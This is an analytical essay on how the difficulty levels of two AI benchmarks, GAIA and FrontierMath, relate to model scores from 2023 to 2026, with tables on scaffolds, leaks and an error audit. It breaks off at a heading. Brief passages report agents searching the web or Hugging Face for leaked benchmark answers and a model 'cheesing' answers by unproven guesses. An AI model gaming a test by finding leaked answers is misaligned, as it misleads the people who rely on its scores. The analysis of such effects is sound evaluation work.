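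The level 3 example starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The system has to identify the smaller one, find his NASA astronaut group, and look up how long each member had spent in space by August 2023. It then has to name the member with the least time, leaving out anyone who never flew, and give that time in minutes. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes.

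None of these lookups is much harder than finding the clinical trial, but there are many more of them and they depend on each other. A system that misidentifies the astronaut in the photograph will research the wrong group and get no credit for doing the rest correctly.

### Human steps as a measure of machine difficulty

GAIA's levels are based on the steps and tools that people used to answer its questions. This is in tension with its makers' warning that tasks hard for people need not be hard for AI. The two positions are partly compatible, because Mialon and colleagues were warning mainly about tests of specialist knowledge, such as law or chemistry, where language models already did well. They wanted questions that are easy to understand but require a long series of accurate actions, which both people and machines can get wrong.

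This defence only works if the system takes roughly the same route as the person, and the paper contains exceptions. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which people had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the facts they looked up. But it failed a puzzle about the missing piece of a Rubik's cube, which requires only reasoning. The paper notes that such puzzles are often level 1, presumably because a difficult chain of reasoning can count as very few steps.

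The part of the rule about tools also has a weakness. The time people needed rose with the number of steps they took but was less clearly related to the number of tools.

### What the first results justified

Two validators checked each of 623 draft questions for GAIA. A draft counted as valid if both agreed with the original answer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. The table shows the results by level, along with the scores of the first AI systems tested.

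| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts valid as written | 75% | 68% | 47% |
| People's success rate on valid questions | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People's average time | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT, which chose its own tools | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

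People succeeded 92% of the time overall, and their success rate fell by less than seven points from level 1 to level 3. The success rate of GPT-4 with plugins fell from 30% to zero. On the logistic scale, the distance between levels 1 and 2 was about 0.3 units for people and 1.4 for GPT-4. The higher levels therefore added much more difficulty for GPT-4 than for people, as GAIA was designed to do.

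"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" concluded that its difficulty levels correlated with the performance of models at the time, and that this strengthened the levels' validity. That was a fair reading, but all four systems tested used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, so the evidence came from essentially one family of models.

In 2023 it was reasonable to say that level 3 was out of reach in practice, but the zeros on it gave no particular reason to think that it needed a different kind of ability. If the step from level 2 to level 3 was as large as the step from level 1 to level 2, GPT-4 with plugins would have had a true solve rate of about 2.6% on level 3, or two questions out of 75, and a 14% chance of solving none.

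The validation also showed that level 3 questions were the hardest to write, so any undetected faults are probably more common at level 3 than at level 1.

### Scores by level from 2023 to 2026

GAIA's makers published the answers to about a third of the questions, the validation set, and kept the answers to the rest, the test set, private. Hugging Face runs the official leaderboard, which now accepts only test-set results. It closed the validation section because those results were "no longer informative".

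The Princeton leaderboard, *GAIA Benchmark*, uses 165 public questions. Its percentages correspond to 53, 86 and 26 questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 93, 159 and 49 in the private set. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 text-only public questions. In the table, the Princeton results are listed by model release date, and "high", "medium" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model was set to do.

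| Date | System | Questions at levels 1, 2, 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | All: 146, 245, 75 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Jun 2026 | System combining four models | Private: 93, 159, 49 | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Generalist scaffold | Public: 53, 86, 26 | 43% | 33% | 12% |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high), Generalist scaffold | Public: 53, 86, 26 | 68% | 64% | 58% |
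| Apr 2025 | o4-mini (low), Generalist scaffold | Public: 53, 86, 26 | 72% | 51% | 54% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (high), Generalist scaffold | Public: 53, 86, 26 | 72% | 67% | 42% |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (medium), Open Deep Research scaffold | Public: 53, 86, 26 | 74% | 63% | 38% |
| Feb 2026 | OpenPangu-72B, ReThinker scaffold | Public, text only: 39, 52, 12 | 79% | 75% | 42% |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, ReThinker scaffold | Public, text only: 39, 52, 12 | 82% | 81% | 83% |

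The top private entry of June 2026 solved 91, 146 and 43 questions at levels 1, 2 and 3. It did slightly better than the human validators at level 1 and almost exactly matched them at levels 2 and 3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from the draft questions.

### Whether the levels kept their order

The Princeton leaderboard lists 23 runs with scores by level. In 20 of them, scores fell from level 1 to level 2 and again from level 2 to level 3. The average scores were 51% on level 1, 42% on level 2 and 28% on level 3. Two of the three exceptions did better on level 3 than on level 2, and the other did better on level 2 than on level 1. No run did better on level 3 than on level 1. Level 3 has only 26 questions, each worth almost four percentage points, so a few reversals are to be expected.

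The order disappears in the last row of the table, where Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on all three levels. This is partly because of the scaffold, ReThinker, which makes five attempts at each question and then selects one answer. At least one attempt was right for 97% of the level 1 questions, 88% of level 2 and 92% of level 3, so level 1 was still the easiest for the model. But the selection step rejected correct answers to six level 1 questions and only one level 3 question, which removed much of level 1's advantage.

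### Whether level 3 rose suddenly

Level 3 scores rose from zero to 88% in 31 months, and steady growth would produce part of that rise. Levels 1 and 2 each gained about 4.7 units on the logistic scale between the 2023 and 2026 results. If level 3 had gained the same amount, GPT-4 with plugins would have scored about 6% on it in 2023, or five questions out of 75. It solved none, so level 3 probably rose somewhat more than the others.

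The step model, in which the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to the number of steps, accounts for most of this difference. In June 2026, success rates at level 3 were those the model predicts for tasks about 1.5 times as long as those at level 2. If the same ratio held in 2023, a system that solved 9.7% of level 2 should have solved about 3% of level 3, or two questions, with a 12% chance of solving none. Greater reliability at each step could therefore have raised the level 3 score from zero to 88% without any new ability.

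The step model fits level 1 less well. Level 2 looks about twice as long as level 1 in 2023 and almost four times as long in 2026, but the 2026 figure depends on just two level 1 questions that the system missed. The calculation also compares scores on all 466 questions with scores on the 301 private ones, and the two systems have little in common, so it can only show that steady improvement would be enough to explain the results.

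Intermediate scores are another sign of gradual progress. The 23 Princeton runs solved between 0 and 15 of the 26 level 3 questions, with no gap in the middle of that range to suggest a sharp transition. However, the runs come from different developers and scaffolds, and this mix could produce intermediate scores even if each family of models had improved abruptly. The table also has no results between November 2023 and February 2025, so it cannot show how abruptly the first level 3 successes arrived.

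The ReThinker results look most like a leap confined to the top level. When Tang and colleagues replaced OpenPangu-72B with Gemini 3 Pro in the same scaffold, the system solved one more question at level 1, three more at level 2 and five more at level 3, where its score doubled from 5 to 10 out of 12. Some of the imbalance again comes from the selection step. If we count every question that at least one of the five attempts solved, the gains are four, two and four questions. Four more questions is still a large share of the 12 at level 3, but too few to establish a leap. The two models also come from different developers, so the comparison does not show progress over time.

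### Models and scaffolds

GAIA's first results showed how much the scaffold affects scores. On level 1, GPT-4 scored 9% without tools, 14% in AutoGPT and 30% with plugins that people chose for it. On level 2, AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone.

The Princeton team has run many of the same models in both its own HAL Generalist Agent, a general-purpose scaffold, and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, a scaffold that specialises in web research. Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research* lists the overall scores for the web research scaffold, so readers can work out which scaffold each run on the GAIA leaderboard used. Princeton University's *HAL*, the project's home page, adds overall scores for newer models in the Generalist scaffold.

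| Model | Overall, Generalist | Overall, Open Deep Research | Level 3, Generalist | Level 3, Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 31% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high) | 69% | 25% | not given | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 64% | 36% | 58% | 23% |
| o4-mini (low) | 58% | 48% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
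| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 58% | 31% | 42% |

Changing the scaffold changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 44 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst models within the Generalist scaffold. The Generalist scored higher in nine of the 12 available pairs, but Claude Opus 4 scored 27 points lower with it. A model's rank on GAIA therefore depends partly on how well it works with the particular scaffold used.

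Some of the low scores probably come from technical failures. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4 scored 58% while its successor, Opus 4.1, scored 28%, and the model is unlikely to have become so much worse in three months. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper on the Princeton project, that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. They also mention a change to OpenAI's interface that broke several scaffolds. Such failures can be expensive. Opus 4.1 at its high setting cost $1,474 to run in Open Deep Research and $562 in the Generalist, where its score was more than twice as high.

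Nine models have scores by level in both scaffolds. On average, the Generalist was ahead by about six points at every level, including level 3, where a better scaffold might be expected to help most because questions can require the most tools. Some models did much better with the Generalist and others much worse, and most of these results come from a single run.

With the scaffold held constant, models improved gradually. In the Generalist scaffold, Anthropic's successive models at the high setting scored 64% (February 2025), 65% (May), 69% (August) and 71% (September). Differences between developers could be much larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025, but in the same scaffold Gemini solved 3 of the 26 level 3 questions and Claude solved 15. A chart that included only Gemini in February and only Claude in March would wrongly show a large jump between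 those months.

Readers cannot separate the model's effect from the scaffold's in the same way on the official leaderboard, because it has no matching runs of other models in the top entry's scaffold.

### Faulty questions and changing web pages

Some of GAIA's questions remain ambiguous despite the validation. *OWL* (2025), a paper on a system of cooperating AI agents, attributed 9.6% of that system's failures on GAIA to ambiguous wording. Users of the public questions have also opened at least four discussion threads on Hugging Face to report wrong answers. These reports may be mistaken, and outsiders cannot check the private answers in the same way because they cannot see them.

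The scoring can introduce errors too. GAIA's standard prompt requires systems to write numbers without commas. But according to a note accompanying a copy of the public questions on Hugging Face, the official scoring program treats a reference answer such as "3,676" as a list of two numbers. A system that followed the instruction and wrote 3676 could therefore be marked wrong.

Mialon and colleagues expected the benchmark to decay as web pages changed or disappeared. They tried to prevent this by using stable sources and specifying dates, as in the ice cream question, and they suggested removing broken questions every year. Websites can also block automated visitors, which would stop an AI system from answering a question that a person still could. All these faults lower scores, and a scaffold that gets around a blocked page can raise scores without a more capable model.

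### Leaked answers

Leaks push scores in the other direction. The public questions come with their answers and the full steps people took to find them, and an AI system with web search can come across this material while working on a question. In *Agents search for answers and find them in this repository* (eengad), a user describes giving a level 1 question to a research assistant, which found the answer on GAIA's own page. In the logs of other tests, Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers. They did not analyse the GAIA logs in this way, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

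A system that found many leaked answers online would also score about equally on all three levels, because copying an answer takes about the same number of steps at level 1 as at level 3. Gemini 3 Pro's even scores in ReThinker, which had access to web search, are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

The private questions are much better protected, and the top entry's scores on them still fall from level 1 to level 3. But anyone can read the questions, and participants run their own systems. Hugging Face requires them to submit only the answers, not a record of the system's reasoning. At the validators' average pace, a person could answer all 301 private questions in about 53 hours. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this, but the answers alone can't rule it out. Mialon and colleagues counted being able to inspect a system's reasoning among GAIA's protections against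 memorised answers, and this protection is missing when a participant submits no record.

The independent results are lower. The best overall score on the Princeton project's home page is 74.5%, while the top official entry scored 93.36%. The questions, models and dates differ, so the gap is not evidence that the official score is wrong. But the highest level 3 score has not had the kind of outside check that the Princeton team gave the results on its own leaderboard.

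### Whether success on level 3 marked a jump

The rise in scores is beyond reasonable doubt. Even the independent runs reached 58% on the public level 3 questions, while GPT-4 with plugins had solved none of the level 3 questions in the full set. Leaks might account for part of the rise, but they would have to be very widespread to account for most of it.

The evidence for a break in trend is weak. Scores on all three levels rose by similar amounts once we allow for their different starting points, and models in a fixed scaffold improved by a few points at a time. Progress may have sped up in 2024, but we would need dated runs of many models on the same questions in the same scaffold to show this.

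The case for a new kind of ability is weaker still. In *OWL*'s analysis, incorrect plans caused four failures at level 2 and four at level 3, although GAIA has more than three times as many level 2 questions. Level 3 also had the most errors in choosing tools and the most cases in which the system reached its context limit. Planning and choosing tools matter at level 2 as well, so level 3 seems to demand more of the same abilities. Some of these abilities may still have a threshold. A system that cannot keep track of a long task will fail it however well it handles each part, so gaining that ability may suddenly let it succeed on many such tasks. GAIA's final answers do not show whether this happened.

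Mialon and colleagues expected level 3 to require a nearly perfect general assistant, but high scores do not show that a system is one. The questions took people 18 minutes on average. They are all in English, and none requires the system to do more on a website than click, so the test excludes tasks such as booking a meeting or posting a comment. A system can therefore solve most of level 3 and still be a poor assistant for work that takes a day or involves acting on someone's behalf.

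Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which covers a later benchmark, gives separate scores for abilities such as searching, handling unclear instructions, adapting to changes and keeping to time limits. A sudden rise in one of these scores would at least show which ability had improved, unlike a rise on GAIA's level 3.

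## FrontierMath's four tiers since 2024

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Within a year another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all of it. GAIA's level 3 mostly requires longer chains of ordinary steps, whereas the rating system for FrontierMath's upper tiers also counts the hours an expert needs to find the key ideas. A rise on FrontierMath is therefore more likely to reflect a new kind of ability. But this rise is harder to interpret, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 38% of the tier's problems between the two results.

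### The problems and who can see them

The first full version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as examples and kept the rest private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. The AI system submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression, and a program checks the answer but not the reasoning.

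Experts rate each problem for background knowledge, creativity and execution. Background ranges from what an advanced high-school student knows to specialist knowledge beyond a graduate student's training. The ratings mean different things for people and for language models. As Second Thoughts points out, models have had a superhuman breadth of knowledge since GPT-4, and by late 2024 OpenAI's o1 could carry out long calculations with few errors. Finding the idea needed to solve a problem remained difficult. A problem that experts rate as hard because it needs obscure knowledge may therefore be fairly easy for a model, while one that needs a single surprising idea may be very hard.

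OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. In the first version, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest. OpenAI could in principle train on the problems it can see, or use them to choose between versions of a model, and either would raise its scores on those problems more than on the others.

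Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Similarly, five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI held back. The groups are small enough that a modest advantage from access could still go undetected. But Anthropic, which doesn't have OpenAI's access, led both parts of the benchmark in June 2026, so access can't be the main reason for high scores.

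### The o3 result of December 2024

When OpenAI announced o3, FrontierMath had only three tiers, and no earlier model had scored above about 2%. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% in a test it ran without Epoch AI's involvement, on an early set of 180 problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was reportedly shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

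The announcement gave no scores by tier. Glazer did give a tally of the problems that Epoch AI had seen models solve up to then: about 40% came from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. These are shares of the solved problems, and they are easy to mistake for solve rates. To convert them, one also needs to know how many problems each tier contains:

solve rate in a tier = overall solve rate × share of solved problems in the tier / share of all problems in the tier

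About a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, half in Tier 2 and a quarter in Tier 3. The table applies Glazer's tally to a model that solves 25% of the whole set.

| | Share of all problems | Share of solved problems | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Tier 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tier 3 | 25% | 10% | 10% |

Tier 2 had the most solutions only because it had the most problems. The solve rates are illustrative, because the tally covered solutions that Epoch AI had seen from models in general rather than from o3 specifically. They still show that a model could score 25% while solving a smaller share of the problems in each harder tier.

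The first successes on Tier 3 would have been weak evidence of a new ability. Suppose an earlier model scored 2% overall and the tiers were the same distance apart on the logistic scale. It would have solved about 0.6% of Tier 3, so probably none of the 45 or so Tier 3 problems in a set of 180. A rise in general ability alone would then take the Tier 3 score from an observed 0% to 10%.

The size of the rise is uncertain too. Glazer later wrote that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two very different scores, one at most 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch AI did not know what produced the higher scores, but Glazer listed extreme amounts of computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possibilities. On the logistic scale, going from 2% to 25% is a gain of 2.8 units, and going from 2% to 10% is a gain of 1.7. Both are large, but up to 1.1 of the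 2.8 units may have come from how OpenAI ran the model.

### Two scores for o3-mini

Two results for o3-mini in early 2025 made the importance of test conditions clearer. OpenAI reported that the model, at its high reasoning setting and with a Python tool, solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including more than 28% of Tier 3. Epoch AI tested the released model in its own scaffold and got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, or that the scores might have differed because OpenAI used the 180-problem set and Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

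The two tests also gave different results for the tiers. In OpenAI's results, Tier 3 was barely harder than the benchmark as a whole. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at its medium setting and found a much higher solve rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. If both results are right, the difference in difficulty between tiers depends on the test conditions as well as the problems. One possible reason is that extra time to calculate and check helps most on problems with long calculations, and those are more common in the upper tiers.

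In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, David Matolcsi (2025) argued that such scores are weak evidence of general mathematical ability. Matolcsi, who won a silver medal at the Olympiad as a student, tried o3-mini on problems he could judge himself. To his knowledge, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. On a Hungarian high-school contest, it did about as well as the country's best eighth grader. One problem was to determine whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. The model failed in every attempt, although five Hungarian students aged about 14 or 15 had solved it.

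Matolcsi thought the main reason was the form of the answers. FrontierMath needs answers that a program can check, and he knew from choosing contest problems that it is surprisingly difficult to write creative problems whose answer is a number. In contests with numerical answers, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had turned out the same way despite their writers' efforts. He argued that o3-mini's scores on Tier 3 and on the whole set were similar because each tier contained a similar share of problems that needed no new idea, not because the model was as good as a researcher.

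Matolcsi wrote that if the next model scored 60%, he would have no way of knowing what had changed. It might have improved by about one school year at proofs. Or the earlier model might already have solved the unexpectedly easy problems, in which case the extra 30 points would require much better reasoning. Equal gains in score can therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and an outsider who can't see the problems can't tell how much a model has improved.

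Glazer confirmed in the comments that no user could get the 32% performance from the public model, so Matolcsi had tested something weaker. But Glazer had also read the records of the high-scoring run, which were extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack until it settled on an approach, rather than going in circles. In terms of the step model, it had become better at recovering from errors. Matolcsi accepted this as an interesting update but kept his main conclusion, which seems right. Better use of computation explains part of the gap between 11% and 32%, but it doesn't show that the model could find the ideas that Olympiad proofs require.

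### How models reached their answers

Glazer had already warned that most Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from shortcuts. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) looked for these shortcuts more systematically in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asking 14 mathematicians to read 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath. OpenAI had shared the records from its own test. Thirteen of them ended in a correct answer.

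In a substantial minority of those 13, the model had guessed part of the way, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing". In one case, it noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove the conjecture. This would have received little credit from someone marking a written proof, but it earned full marks from FrontierMath's grading program. In most of the 13, however, the reviewers judged that the model had solved the problem as its author intended.

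That assessment is milder than Glazer's remark about shortcuts, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Glazer was discussing the upper tiers and an earlier group of solutions, while the 13 correct answers are not broken down by tier. OpenAI also supplied only some of its records, so those records may not be typical of the whole test.

The mathematicians agreed that the model knew an enormous amount. They gave it at least three points out of five for bringing in relevant results on about two-thirds of the problems, even where the authors had hidden which techniques to use. They found it weaker at extending what it knew. One wrote that it tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. Another suggested that AI might find an Olympiad problem for eighth-graders harder than counting the points on a certain kind of curve over a large finite field, because the Olympiad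 problem needs a new idea. About three-quarters of the records contained invented or misremembered material, often formulas.

This profile fits the concern about the ratings. A model with vast knowledge, a reasonable ability to sustain long work and little creativity could solve some Tier 3 problems and fail some in Tier 1. Its success on the top tier would reflect its knowledge more than its insight.

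Shortcuts also occurred on Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI concluded that the model had probably found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. Epoch AI allows literature searches, so the solution was valid. Finding a forgotten paper is a useful research skill, but the problem was placed in Tier 4 to test a different one.

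### Repeated runs and what they measured

Running a model many times helps explain its score and takes less expert time than reading its solutions. In October 2025, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and compared them with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a separate OpenAI system that could search the web. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once.

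| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | – |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. If this pattern continued, GPT-5 would never get much above 46%, and Epoch AI put its limit below 50%.

Epoch AI then pooled these results with 79 other runs of various models. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Of those 165 problems, 140 were each solved in at least two of the six groups of runs, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that nothing else had solved. To estimate the models' combined limit, Epoch AI added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for the other models, which gave 70%. This was meant as a cautious upper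 estimate, since it assumes that the extra problems would not overlap.

A score could rise substantially without any new problem becoming solvable. If GPT-5 had reliably solved every problem it solved at least once in 32 runs, its score would have risen from 29% to 46%. A later model that reliably solved everything in the pool would have scored 57%, nearly twice the best single run at the time. That would look like a jump on a chart, but Epoch AI would count it as better reliability because every problem had been solved before.

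Whether Tier 4 results show models solving new problems or solving old ones more reliably depends on the starting date. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in early 2026. Earlier models had already solved all but one of these, so the model was mainly more reliable than earlier models taken together. But in October 2025, models had collectively solved only nine Tier 4 problems, so at least nine of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 were still unsolved then. Two corrections that Epoch AI made in January 2026, one to its grading program and one to a problem's wording, might explain two of those nine. Even without them, at least seven problems went from unsolved to solved in a few months.

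Each new model added only a little to the list, but the additions over several releases were substantial. This pattern is consistent with gradual progress, and it suggests a weakness in the distinction. If developers release models often enough, almost every gain will look like an improvement in reliability, because some earlier model will have solved each problem once by luck. Measuring gains from a fixed starting date avoids this problem.

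Making more attempts can also produce about the same score as using more computation per attempt. In ten further runs at its highest reasoning setting, the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run.

### The audit of June 2026

All of these results came from a benchmark with far more mistakes than anyone had realised. An early sign came in 2025, when Matolcsi took five minutes to find that the first of the public example problems, which had been online for four months, made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong but thought models could still follow the intended meaning.

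When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, it announced that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. The counts in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

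| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the second version, while their ranking stayed similar. The ranking changed little because faulty problems had lowered every model's score. Comparisons between models on the same version are therefore still useful, but comparisons over time are less reliable if they mix scores from the two versions.

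GPT-5.5 Pro is a useful test case. A public table of results, most of them from Epoch AI, lists the model at 39.6% on the old Tier 4 in April 2026, which corresponds to 19 of 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private problems. Suppose that GPT-5.5 Pro earned all 19 successes on problems without errors and would repeat each of them. Three calculations then show what the audit alone could do to its score:

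- Removing seven unsolved problems raises it to 19 of 41, or 46%.
- If the model also solves the 12 corrected problems as often as the sound ones, where it got 19 of 29, its score becomes about 66%.
- If it solves all 12, it reaches 31 of 41, or 76%.

Correcting the benchmark could therefore raise the same model's score by anywhere from a few points to 36. A score above 76% from that model on version 2 would need a further cause, such as a luckier run or a larger budget. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, a rise of 48 points in two months. On the middle calculation, the audit accounts for 26 of those points.

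The effect is much smaller for weaker models. GPT-5 Pro had solved six private problems in version 1, and the grading correction of January 2026 should have brought it to seven, or 15%. On version 2 it scored 19.5%, or eight of 41. The method behind the 66% estimate predicts about ten, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro may be somewhat high. Weaker models should still gain less from the correction, because a benchmark that gives no credit on two-fifths of its problems lowers every model's score by two-fifths, which is more points for a stronger model. The errors had therefore made progress look slower than it was, and the correction made much of that progress appear to have happened in June.

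The audit also casts doubt on the ceiling that Epoch AI found in repeated runs. As of October 2025, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had never been solved by any model. GPT-5 failed another 100 times on each of ten of these. The audit found errors in 43% of all problems in those tiers. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes reach the recorded answer despite flawed wording. But if many of the unsolved problems were faulty, more attempts at them would not have helped, and the ceiling may have been largely due to errors in the benchmark rather than the models' limits. On one public problem with an error in its wording, several models had correctly answered the question as written.

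### Whether Tier 4 was harder for models

When Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the research-level problems in Tier 4 were no harder for it than the rest. The scores of two earlier models on both parts suggest that AI systems had once found Tier 4 harder and that this gap had since closed.

| Model | Version | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Gap in logistic units |
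|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% | −0.1 |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the lower tiers, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap in version 1. Technical failures don't explain it either. Connection errors affected 3% of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at lower-tier problems and 6% at Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers. Without the affected problems, the model would score about 39% on the lower tiers and 20% on Tier 4.

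There is good evidence that the largest gap had shrunk, but only weak evidence on whether any gap remained. If Fable 5 still had a gap of 0.5 units, as GPT-5.4 Pro did, its 87% on the lower tiers would predict 80% on Tier 4, or 33 of 41 problems. It solved 36, but a model with a true rate of 80% would do at least that well about one time in seven. A gap of 1.0, like Gemini 3 Pro's, fits this result much less well.

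The errors also make it uncertain whether Tier 4 scores rose more than scores on the lower tiers. Taken at face value, scores from GPT-5.4 Pro to Fable 5 rose by 37 points on Tiers 1 to 3 and by 50 on Tier 4, or by 1.9 and 2.5 units on the logistic scale. But if no faulty problem in version 1 ever earned credit, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% of those in Tier 4. The lower tiers would then show no improvement between the two models, and the whole gain would be on Tier 4.

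That assumption is extreme, and remaining errors in the lower tiers might also have kept Fable 5 from scoring higher there. Testing the same older models on both parts of version 2 would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, a table that mixes the two versions is consistent with either steady growth or a special gain on research-level problems.

### The last points on Tier 4

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, claiming that it "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its score as 97.6% (40 of 41 problems), against 83% for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41. The table gives some version 2 results, so the change of problems in June does not affect the comparison.

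| Model | Date | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 (model version) | 19.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 (version 2 results) | 87.8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 (test) | 39.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 (test) | 97.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 (test) | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 (test) | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 (test) | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 (test) | 78.0% |
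| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 (test) | 26.8% |

Scores rose from 19.5% for GPT-5 Pro to 97.6% for Astra in 11 months, but it is doubtful that this rise broke a trend. Claude Fable 5 came about eight months after GPT-5 Pro and scored 3.4 logistic units higher. Three more months at that pace would lead to a score of about 96%, or 39 problems, and Astra solved 40. A line through two models from different companies is a crude trend, but it is enough to show that Astra's score need not be a surprise. If there was a surprising jump, it came earlier, between GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5, and the scores alone can't show whether progress in that period was even.

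Models tested in the second half of 2026 scored anywhere from 5% to 100%, and several were close to 40% or 50%, so there is no sign of a gap in the middle either. As on GAIA, though, the mix of developers could hide a sudden change within one company's models.

Tier 4 can no longer show how much the leading models are improving. The top five models in the results table that includes GPT-5.5 Pro scored between 87.8% and 100%, a difference of five problems. If two equally good models failed five problems between them, one model would have all five failures about one time in 18. Each score is also the best from several settings for that model, which favours lucky runs. The tier still separates models well lower in the table. Mistral Large 4 and Gemini 4 Argon are 51 points apart, which luck can't plausibly explain.

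### Astra on unsolved problems

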